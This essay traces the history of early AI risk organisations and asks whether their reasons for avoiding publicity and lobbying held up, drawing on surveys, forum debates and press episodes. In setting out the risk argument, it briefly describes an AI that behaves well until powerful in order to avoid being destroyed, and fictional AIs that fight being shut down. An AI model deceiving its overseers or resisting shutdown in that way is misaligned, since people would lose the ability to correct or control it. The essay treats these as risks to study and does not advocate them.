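# Why early AI risk strategists avoided the press and politics, and whether their reasons held up

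## Who worried about AI before 2014, and how public they were

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a handful of small organisations did most of the work on it. Until about 2022, most people in the field thought that media campaigns and political lobbying would do more harm than good, so they kept to research, private persuasion and building a community of people who understood the problem. They worried less about the AI of their day than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the superintelligence that might follow, which would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

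People had worried publicly about AI long before 2014. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects the early history. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Singularity Institute at the time, wrote it under his forum name. It starts in 1863, when Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended destroying them all. Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good described what he later called an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, and in 1970 he proposed an association to consider the matter. Because the worry was already public, later strategists could choose only how forcefully to press it, and with whom.

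### The groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By its own account, in a strategy update by MIRI (2024), it began with the aim of reaching smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment and then called Friendly AI: designing AI to pursue goals that are good for people. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, and from 2013 it concentrated on mathematics. (Policy and public communication became its priorities only in 2023.)

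The early phases were probably less distinct than that, and the change around 2003 looks like the end of a gradual rethink. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the public wiki Timelines, the institute's founding mission already called for a "Friendly" AI, and Yudkowsky published a long document, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001.

The best known product of the community-building years is LessWrong, a web forum on human reasoning. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 with his posts from Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and Robin Hanson were the main writers. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills the research needed until there were enough people to carry it on. Anyone could read the forum, but the institute also used it to find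 recruits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject around 2011, after the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) outgrew the book. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014.

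Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were on their way to a conference dinner. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that Tallinn said he spent a lot of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to AI risk. The two joined with the astronomer Martin Rees and put up a website in June 2012. Under Rees's influence the centre also took on engineered viruses, runaway climate change and other dangers.

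Open Philanthropy, the large funder, arrived last, growing out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) records co-founder Holden Karnofsky's view that AI risk deserved serious discussion, that it was a shame so many people laughed it off, and that the Singularity Institute was nonetheless not a strong choice for donors. The Open Philanthropy Project made AI risk a priority cause only in March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). That year it recommended $1,186,000 for a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, which was founded in 2014. The field was still tiny, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

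### The argument they wanted people to hear

The argument that AI endangers people does not require it to hate them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) presents its version under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" and treats robot rebellions as science fiction. An AI can pursue almost any goal better with more energy, raw material and computing power, and people need some of those resources to stay alive. If the AI is much more capable than people and its goal gives their survival no weight, it takes what it can use and they die as a side effect.

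Bostrom's standard illustration, which GiveWell repeated, is an AI that manages a factory and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then increasingly large parts of the universe, into paperclips. The AI may understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal is to make paperclips, not to please its owners. In the University of Cambridge article that introduced CSER, Price gave the example of gorillas, which are dying out mainly because people control the environment in ways that suit people, rather than because people are hostile to gorillas.

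Yudkowsky and colleagues added reasons to think the problem would be hard to fix late. An AI with bad goals might behave well until it was powerful, because people would otherwise destroy it, so a system that looked safe might not be. Progress might also be sudden, because an AI that was good at AI research could improve itself faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. And human values are very complicated, in ways people cannot see by introspection, so a good goal is hard to write down.

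Each of these steps is open to dispute. GiveWell, which on balance thought the risk worth preparing for, pointed out that the argument depends on an AI that can plan and act across a wide range of subjects. Narrower systems, or tools that only answer questions, might come first and change the situation. An AI with a bad goal might tamper with its own reward signal and have no use for the planet. Progress might also be gradual, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of strong human players to beating everyone. But GiveWell also found that many critics were answering a different argument, about conscious machines with negative emotions. Anyone thinking of taking the case to a mass audience had to allow for this confusion, because the argument depends on the difference between hostility and indifference, and even educated readers kept mixing up the two.

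### How quiet was quiet work?

Those who worried about AI before 2014 were not very public in some years. SIAI held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI, at Stanford in May 2006 and repeated it every year through 2012. Timelines also lists an advocacy director in 2004, an outreach blog and an introductory YouTube video in 2007, and a media director in 2009. Several of the institute's larger donors first learned of it through a Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky published serially from 2010.

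MIRI has described this period in two ways that do not quite match. In its strategy for 2013, it wrote that public outreach had been "a major focus" and that the Summits had brought its mission to thousands of people (MIRI 2013). In its 2024 update, it wrote that it had spent most of its past on research and on outreach to technical audiences, who might do the work themselves. Both can be true, because Yudkowsky and colleagues counted the Summits as academic networking in their 2010 paper. The Summits were open to the public, but the institute mainly hoped to attract researchers and other collaborators, and was much less concerned with reaching voters.

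MIRI had a small audience by the standards of the mass media. Its *2013 in Review* reports that its new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month, about double the figure for the old one, and that its Facebook page had about 5,000 likes. A separate site explaining Friendly AI drew 50 visitors a month.

In 2013 MIRI sharply cut its outreach. It doubted that doing more would add much, and it thought FHI and CSER were better placed because they had the prestige of elite universities. Neither reason was that publicity does damage, so a group's silence was not always a sign that it feared publicity. MIRI still wanted the outreach to happen but preferred that others do it. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it named those it was leaving the work to: FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others such as the writer James Barrat.

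MIRI also had positive reasons to work on mathematics. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant from MIRI says that technical progress had to start at the institute "since no one else will" make it. Mathematics also let MIRI approach academics without first convincing them that AI was dangerous, because mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem, such as how a system that rewrites itself can trust its next version, whether or not they think it is socially important. MIRI was evidently pleased to report that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours.

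The universities were more at ease with the press. FHI's researchers wrote for *New Scientist*, BBC Future and other popular outlets, and one of them, Stuart Armstrong, published a short popular book on AI in 2014. Rees had written *Our Final Century*, on catastrophic risks in general, in 2003. But Sandberg remembers that people at FHI often worried about *too much* media exposure, which took time and attention and sometimes set off "cascades of misunderstanding". CSER's founders announced their centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, and the announcement was widely covered. The South China Morning Post was among the papers that covered its first public lecture. A 2013 progress report, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, promised regular media engagement and said another Cambridge centre would help CSER make links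 with policy. The founders were still guarded about publicity. Price told Hebden that they had filled their advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

The groups did little campaigning for laws. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offers would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. They wanted international cooperation to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win, but they listed it among the subjects for research and made no demand of any government.

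The clearest short statement of the prevailing attitude dates from August 2017, when the blogger Zach Freitas-Groff published *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. He had asked whether AI safety efforts should include public outreach. The predominant view, he reported, was that only research was useful for the time being and that "even outreach to elites should wait". He was not persuaded that winning over the public would backfire, though the answers had moved him towards seeing why it might.

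This is one man's impression, not a survey, though he was a sympathetic outsider who asked around and heard this view often enough to call it predominant. His account also describes what people thought better than what they did, because some of them were already talking to elites. Sandberg notes that Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and that FHI opened a programme on the governance of AI in 2017, the year of Freitas-Groff's post.

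### Five fears and three questions

Behind the reluctance lay five fears about what publicity would do:

1. Journalists would turn the argument into a story about killer robots, and the public would laugh at it or fear the wrong thing.
2. Scientists and funders would take anyone who made the argument in public for a crank, and would stay away from the field.
3. Publicity would bring in enthusiasts who were unsuited to the work and would drag down its quality.
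4. Alarmed politicians would make rules before anyone knew what the rules should require, and the mistakes would be hard to undo.
5. Warnings about the power of AGI would persuade investors and governments to build it.

Each of these fears is a prediction that publicising AI risk will have a particular effect and that this effect will do a particular kind of damage. It implies that keeping quiet avoids the damage. Testing each fear therefore means asking whether the predicted effect followed when publicity came, whether it did the damage the strategists expected, and whether silence prevented that damage.

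The first two questions can have different answers. For example, newspapers may print a picture of a film robot above an article without putting off any researchers or donors. A "yes" to the first question also needs care, because publicity about AI risk tended to coincide with advances in AI, and a government or an investor may have been responding to the advances.

The hardest question is whether silence prevented anything, since nobody saw what would have happened if the strategists had spoken up early. Small groups stayed fairly quiet for more than a decade, and publicity came afterwards, when AI systems had become far more impressive. Audiences in 2015 or 2023 may have reacted quite differently from an audience in 2005, so their reaction is an imperfect guide to how the public would have received an early campaign. The strategists also controlled little of the publicity about AI. Two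 institutes with budgets of $1 million each could decline interviews, but they had no say over novelists, film studios or the companies building AI.

If a harm occurred while the strategists were still keeping quiet, their silence did not prevent it, although it may have delayed it. It is harder to tell whether silence prevented the harms that did not occur, because hardly anyone outside the field may have cared enough about AGI to ridicule, regulate or fund it.

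## Fear that the press would turn the argument into Terminator stories

In the 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity, tries to wipe it out, and sends a cyborg back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. People who worked on AI risk expected journalists to mention the film whenever the subject came up, and they expected the comparison to do harm. When they explained why, they tended to treat two claims that need different evidence as one.

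One claim is that readers who see a metal skeleton with red eyes above an article will take the subject for a joke and stop reading. The other is that readers may take the article seriously but misunderstand the danger, thinking it is robots that hate people when the argument is about very capable systems with the wrong goals. Ridicule would reduce attention to the field, whereas confusion could draw plenty of attention to the wrong questions, such as whether machines are conscious.

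Either harm can happen only if a journalist or editor adds a reference to the film, a reader notices it, and it changes what the reader thinks. The evidence that journalists added such references is much stronger than the evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

### What the papers printed

CSER's founders announced their centre in November 2012, and a LessWrong user made a rough count of Terminator references in 16 news stories about the launch, which a post on the forum had listed. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only one, in *New Scientist*, had no such picture and mentioned neither the films nor HAL, the computer that turns against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another user had heard an item about the launch on American public radio, which lasted about thirty seconds and included a clip of Arnold Schwarzenegger saying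 "Hasta la vista, baby."

This is one person's tally, in a forum comment, of stories that somebody else had happened to collect. Nobody drew a sample, and people who were already irritated by the film may have been quicker to notice stories that used it. But with fifteen stories out of sixteen, the list would have to be very lopsided before one could doubt that journalists reached for science fiction as a matter of habit. (They did it again when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave their warnings, and with the open letter of 2015.)

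The tally is a poor guide to tone, since a story can mention a film without mocking anyone. The *Guardian*, for example, put a reference to the Terminator in the header of an article that Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, had written himself. The article was short and clear, contained no science fiction, and dealt more with other catastrophic risks than with AI. But anyone who read only the header would have learned that Cambridge was worried about robots, and nothing about engineered viruses.

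### Does the film get the argument wrong?

By 2018 the complaint was routine. In an interview that year the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious AI "genuinely a cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky replied that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who insisted on putting "a picture of the Terminator on every single article". In March 2021 Matt Yglesias, host of the podcast *The Weeds*, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like the film, and went further than Harris and Yudkowsky by saying that science fiction had "sort of damaged" the work. She said people imagine robots with guns that develop a deep loathing for humanity, and naturally find that ridiculous.

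In Piper's account, people ridicule the argument because they have the wrong story in mind. If so, a communicator who corrects the story should be able to stop the ridicule.

Both remarks appear in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer under the name skluug, who quoted them to disagree with them. Skluug would have answered yes to Yglesias's question, because apart from the time travel, Skynet is what people who work on AI risk are worried about. They worry that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals, which is also why rogue AI makes a plausible film plot. A listener who has seen the film already understands the outline, so starting by telling them the film is all wrong wastes a good starting point and makes them feel stupid.

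The essay is strongest on the plot, in which Skynet kills people because they might stop it, not out of hatred. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination in a microsecond. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. HAL turns on its crew for the same reason. This is a standard step in the case for AI risk, which holds that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. skluug suspects that people who complain about hateful machines are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI delivers a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

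skluug guesses that advocates keep denying that AI risk resembles *The Terminator* because people find the film silly and advocates do not want them to find AI risk silly too. skluug calls this fundamentally dishonest, though more from motivated reasoning than deliberate deceit, and also short-sighted. Much of what people find silly in the film is that an AI exterminates humanity. If a speaker disowns the film and then describes an AI exterminating humanity, the audience will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

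skluug concedes that the film leaves things out. It shows a more or less fair fight, and the machines never do anything especially clever, whereas a superintelligence might win before anyone noticed a war. (On that point, skluug remarks, the honest comparison would be "worse than Terminator".) Some researchers also expect a less sudden catastrophe than the one Skynet causes.

The films also differ from the argument in ways that could confuse people. Skynet attacks because people threaten it, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker would do harm without being provoked. Someone who learned about AI risk from *The Terminator* might conclude that an AI is safe as long as nobody provokes it. The second film emphasizes the moment when Skynet becomes self-aware, but the argument doesn't depend on self-awareness.

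The script also can't settle what people remember of the film. skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but Piper was talking about the picture in people's heads, and a viewer may well forget two lines of dialogue and remember the skeleton with the gun. Experts worry about that picture too. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, found specialists who thought that popular culture polarises opinion about AI and distracts the public from what the technology can currently do. But these are experts' beliefs about the public, and testing how a film image affects readers would require showing it to some of them and not to others.

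### What film imagery does to readers

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came close to testing the effect of the newspaper picture. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI, along with a statement that AI could solve many of the world's problems, a statement that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither. The researchers also varied the pictures at random. One group saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, another saw two real household robots, and a third saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film. The rest saw no picture. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers averaged into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

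The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they made a small one in combination with the text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful statement. The low score fits poorly with the ridicule claim. If a Terminator turned a warning into a joke, people who saw the two together should have dismissed the warning. But the survey measured support for AI, and a person can dislike AI without believing that it might kill everybody.

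Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, found much the same with autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots" in the hope of getting attention. They described their experiment on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of science fiction films and series they had seen, putting this question to half of them before the questions about weapons and to the other half afterwards. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not change how many people opposed them, and for the sample as a whole neither did a reminder of the films. Only the keenest science fiction viewers were different: they were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and more so still if the films had just come up. So the people who knew the killer robots of the cinema best were also the most worried about real ones. (Perhaps worried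 people watch more of these films, but that would not explain why the reminder strengthened their opposition.)

Carpenter wrote on the blog *Duck of Minerva* that the label "killer robots" seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign, even though it did not change public opinion. This fits the launch of CSER well. Science fiction strongly influences the people who write and illustrate the news, but has much less effect on their readers.

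Stories may still influence people in ways neither side of the dispute had in mind. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, none of them about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics.

The largest experimental study of headlines tested a different claim, made by many critics of the AI risk argument. They argue that talk of extinction is a false story that draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third,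 in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was or how much it would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms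 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result was just short of significance after correction, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The first result bears on the fear of ridicule, because readers who found the whole idea laughable should not have become more concerned after reading five headlines about it. But ChatGPT had rewritten these headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone even, and they were presumably much more sober than the ones CSER got. The experiments show how people respond to a sober presentation of the claim, but they provide little evidence about how mentioning the Terminator would have changed that response.

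The result also covers only individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, accepts the result as evidence against the idea that extinction stories simply distract people, but leaves open whether the stories shift the attention of funders and regulators.

Even Hoes kept the association with films, writing in a post announcing the results that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom" (quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*). Some critics make the comparison part of their analysis. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) analyses British news coverage of AI existential risk as the construction of a technological myth. Criticism of this kind treats the resemblance to fiction as a reason to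 study who tells the story and who profits from it, without ridiculing the argument or mistaking it for one about hateful robots. A reader who takes up that question may never ask whether the story is true. The strategists seldom described this kind of damage, and survey experiments with the general public are unlikely to detect it.

### Laughter at the White House

Anyone who expected ridicule could have cited the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. An open letter had just called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky had written that a pause did not go far enough. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed.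 Doocy said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Reporters laughed several more times before Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama and moved on.

Yudkowsky's argument changed as reporters retold it. His sentence, which Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* prints in full, is about the likely result of building "a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like present conditions. Doocy's version was that everyone dies without an indefinite pause on AI development, with no mention of superhuman AI. A minute later he asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, which is the turning point in Skynet's story but isn't in Yudkowsky's sentence. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* billed the exchange in its headline as a grilling about the slaughter of all life on Earth in a "Robot Apocalypse", although nobody mentions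 robots in the transcript. In the *Independent*, the headline on the report by Asher (2023) opened with Jean-Pierre's laugh.

Within two days journalists had both laughed at the argument and garbled it. But they laughed before anyone had garbled it very much, and nobody had mentioned a film. A deadpan question about an accurate quotation made them laugh, and Jean-Pierre's first response was to compliment Doocy on his delivery. This is much closer to skluug's account than to Piper's. The claim that everyone will die sounds absurd even without any reference to films, and communicators would still have had to make it if newspapers had never mentioned the Terminator.

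Officials took up the subject despite the laughter. Jean-Pierre said the administration was "taking this very seriously". Five days later Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss AI, and when a reporter asked whether it was dangerous he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be," as Miller reported in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023). In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), he talks about privacy, bias, disinformation and the mental health of young people, and tells companies to make sure their products are safe before they release them, which falls well short of Yudkowsky's view. By autumn the question of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament, as Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, observed in *Big bang, low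 bar*. The British government then held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November.

Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) says he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film one evening at Camp David with his aide Bruce Reed. The film's villain, a sentient rogue AI, sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed recalled that if Biden had not been concerned about AI already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed told the story on the day the order was announced, and it doesn't show that the film led to the order. But it is the only case here of a film about rogue AI reaching a person with the power to act on it, and the film seems to have made him more concerned. It may also have given him the wrong reason for concern, since its villain is sentient.

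### Do people find the idea absurd?

The reporters in a briefing room are a small group and not representative of the public. Polls suggest that many Americans find it believable that AI could cause human extinction, but few worry much about it. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post by Noah Wilson on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a YouGov poll in which 17% of people thought it very likely that AI would lead to human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. Another survey estimated that 72% of American adults worry little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Wilson also quotes a finding by the research group Rethink Priorities that Americans see a real possibility of extinction within fifty years but still expect AI to do more good than harm.

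These pollsters did not ask whether the idea was ridiculous, and some people will answer "somewhat likely" to almost any question. Even so, 44% is a large share to agree with an idea the public supposedly laughs at. The polls suggest that people are indifferent to it, which would disappoint a campaigner just as much as ridicule but calls for a different remedy.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied that indifference directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for campaign and policy organisations and wanted to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each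 set. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

A test of this kind ranks messages, so the one in last place may still be fairly persuasive. People may have passed it over because it seemed remote, hopeless or too unpleasant to think about. Trippenbach and colleagues favour explanations of that sort: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. They do add that killer robots and charismatic heroes can make the subject seem to belong with "superhero villains". But they did not test any of these explanations in the survey, and they also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which would be hard to explain if films were making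 the subject a joke.

The fear of confusion held up better than the fear of ridicule, but it was a weak reason for staying quiet. The films existed anyway, and where the strategists kept silent, a person who wondered about dangerous AI had little else to go on. Explanation does seem to change how people picture AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several short definitions of AI on the public, and the two best ones made people think more of a system that detects patterns in data and less of a sentient or conscious being. These were only definitions, though, and they corrected only the films' suggestion that AI is conscious.

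In March 2026, three years after the laughter at the White House, an audience at Harvard heard a fuller explanation. They attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is almost the same claim that Doocy had read out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they arrived far more worried than the general public. But of those who had known little about it beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and a fifth lowered it.

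## Fear of being taken for cranks by scientists and funders

The experts at the Harvard event, none of whom left more worried than they came, belong to the audience the early strategists cared about most. A small field can survive public ridicule, but it can't do much without computer scientists to work on the problem and donors to pay them. Around 2010, so few of either were interested that losing a handful would have hurt the field.

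When an expert takes an advocate for a crank, the problem lies with the advocate. A mathematician who reads an advocate's own website and decides that the writer has an inflated idea of himself can only blame the writer, whereas a reader who sees a picture of a metal skeleton above an article can blame the newspaper. Explaining that the argument isn't about robots would not help, because the mathematician may already have understood it.

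### The dispute of 2010

LessWrong users debated this in August 2010, when a graduate student in pure mathematics published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* there. He mentions the post as his own in comments on GiveWell's blog, which he signs Jonah S. He wanted more people to think seriously about existential risk, and he thought SIAI was making that less likely.

He described how one claim that an audience finds incredible can discredit a whole subject. Each listener half-consciously marks down everything else the speaker says, much as forum users vote a post down. Listeners who know that the speaker campaigns against existential risk mark down that subject too. People who have never heard the speaker then avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with it. The effect is the same if the original claim was true, so a speaker with too little credibility can raise the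 risk of extinction merely by warning about it.

Jonah S. thought that listeners react worst when they suspect a speaker is after status. As an example, he cited Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit Yudkowsky. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up. Even if such claims were correct, Jonah S. wrote, outsiders had no way of checking them.

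He had seen the start of this chain himself. Most of the clever people he had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. He inferred the rest, and better evidence would have been hard to get, since people who decide against working on a subject leave no trace in it. Even so, he drew the drastic conclusion that donating to SIAI made extinction more likely, and he advised donors to withhold their money until the institute required its staff to be careful about what they claimed.

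The post reports that the researcher Carl Shulman agreed SIAI had done the subject some harm but thought it had done more good. Vassar, as Jonah S. understood him, held that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use anyway. Jonah S. allowed that he might have misunderstood, and invited Vassar to state his position publicly. If Jonah S. understood him correctly, Vassar's view was convenient, because it let him dismiss every lost supporter as not worth having. The view was also mistaken, because nobody can investigate every prediction of the end of the world, and it is reasonable to filter them first by whether the person making them seems to have good judgement.

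One newcomer commented that the post was, if anything, an understatement. The forum's writers had convinced him that the world should take technological risks far more seriously. He nevertheless kept meeting things there that outsiders would read as "crackpottery", and after a recent quarrel had driven a regular contributor away, he wondered whether he wanted any connection with the site. His comment supports one part of the chain and undermines another. He felt the fear of association, but his bad impression of the messengers had not spread to the message. (Further down, two other commenters went through the same published checklists for recognising a cult. One concluded that LessWrong probably was one, and the other that it probably wasn't.)

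In February 2014, Jonah S. added a note saying that his picture of SIAI had been "somewhat unrepresentative". He wrote that his concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than he thought at the time. He said the criticisms no longer applied to the institute, but he did not retract the theory.

The theory does not fit the best documented funder of the period very well. Holden Karnofsky took AI risk seriously but did not recommend SIAI to donors, and he gave his reasons in the comments on GiveWell's blog. The arguments for existential risk charities sounded to him as though they would be equally good whatever the facts were about the world, the plans or the people involved. He couldn't put SIAI's chance of success above any particular number, however small, and he trusted projects more if they expected some tangible result in the short or medium term. These objections did not concern anyone's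 manner or self-regard, and better public relations could not have answered them. Karnofsky also stayed interested in AI risk after turning down SIAI, whereas the theory says people tend to dismiss the subject along with the organization. He is only one donor, though, and an unusually careful one.

### A talk that wins people over and still does harm

Jonah S. and his two critics disagreed about quantities that nobody had measured. The following numbers are invented to show how the disagreement works.

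Suppose an advocate speaks to 180 members of the public and 20 AI researchers. The talk persuades 40 of the public and 2 of the researchers, and it puts off 5 other researchers who might otherwise have become interested. It has won over 42 people and lost 5, but if one researcher can do as much for the field as 20 members of the public, it has done net harm. The gain is equivalent to 80 members of the public and the loss to 100.

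| Invented case | Public persuaded | Researchers persuaded | Researchers lost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | +40 | +40 | −100 | −20 |
| Each lost researcher also discourages one colleague | +40 | +40 | −200 | −120 |
| The talk puts off 3 researchers instead of 5 | +40 | +40 | −60 | +20 |
| The lost researchers would never have been any use | +40 | +40 | 0 | +80 |

The second case includes the fear of association that Jonah S. described. Shulman's view resembles the third case and Vassar's the fourth. In the case as described, the talk does harm if one researcher counts for more than about 13 members of the public, so whether it does harm depends heavily on how much the field needs experts, and in 2010 the field needed them badly.

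Two assumptions in the table favour keeping quiet. The first is that silence scores zero, which is right only if nobody else gives a worse talk to the same people. The second is that a bad impression is permanent. If the five researchers change their minds ten years later, because their colleagues have or because AI has improved, the field loses ten years of their help rather than their whole careers.

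### The people who build AI

Even a tactful campaign against AI risk would have faced another difficulty. Its obvious demand would have been slower AI research, and the field most needed to win over the people doing that research.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail, and would also make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes him in order to disagree, and says that Yudkowsky also worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading labs. She found a related argument in the blogger Scott Alexander's work, that many AI developers were friends of the safety community, and that pressing for slower progress would betray them and lose goodwill that helped labs take safety seriously.

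AI safety advocates and AI developers were friends, which Alexander found odd. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), he imagines oil companies and environmental activists as two beloved parts of one "fossil fuel community", whose members all go to the same parties. He says AI safety works like this. Safety advocates with friends among the developers have more to lose from a public campaign than Greenpeace does.

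AI researchers also distrusted publicity for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky. Yann LeCun, who later ran Facebook's AI lab, wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Funders cut budgets when the field fell short of excited forecasts, and to researchers who remembered this, anyone announcing that AI might take over the world was another source of hype. In a LessWrong discussion the same year, a participant compared the situation to the debate over genetically modified food. Bad arguments against GM food, the participant said, had led many self-described sceptics to treat defending it as a duty, and bad arguments about AI might likewise persuade gifted engineers that they could safely build AGI. Another participant asked what harm the bad arguments about GM food had done, since they hardly stopped geneticists from learning about the real dangers.

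Grace replies to Byrnes that caution serves researchers too, since they presumably don't want to destroy the world and many of them already think AI might. She also dislikes describing calls for caution as betrayal. Developers may well punish people who argue for caution, but she thinks advocates should then say that they fear punishment. Advocates who call their own caution a "defection" grant developers a right to endanger everyone, and may teach them to feel betrayed. Plenty of people outside the safety community also have a stake in slower progress, and they could ask for it without betraying any friends.

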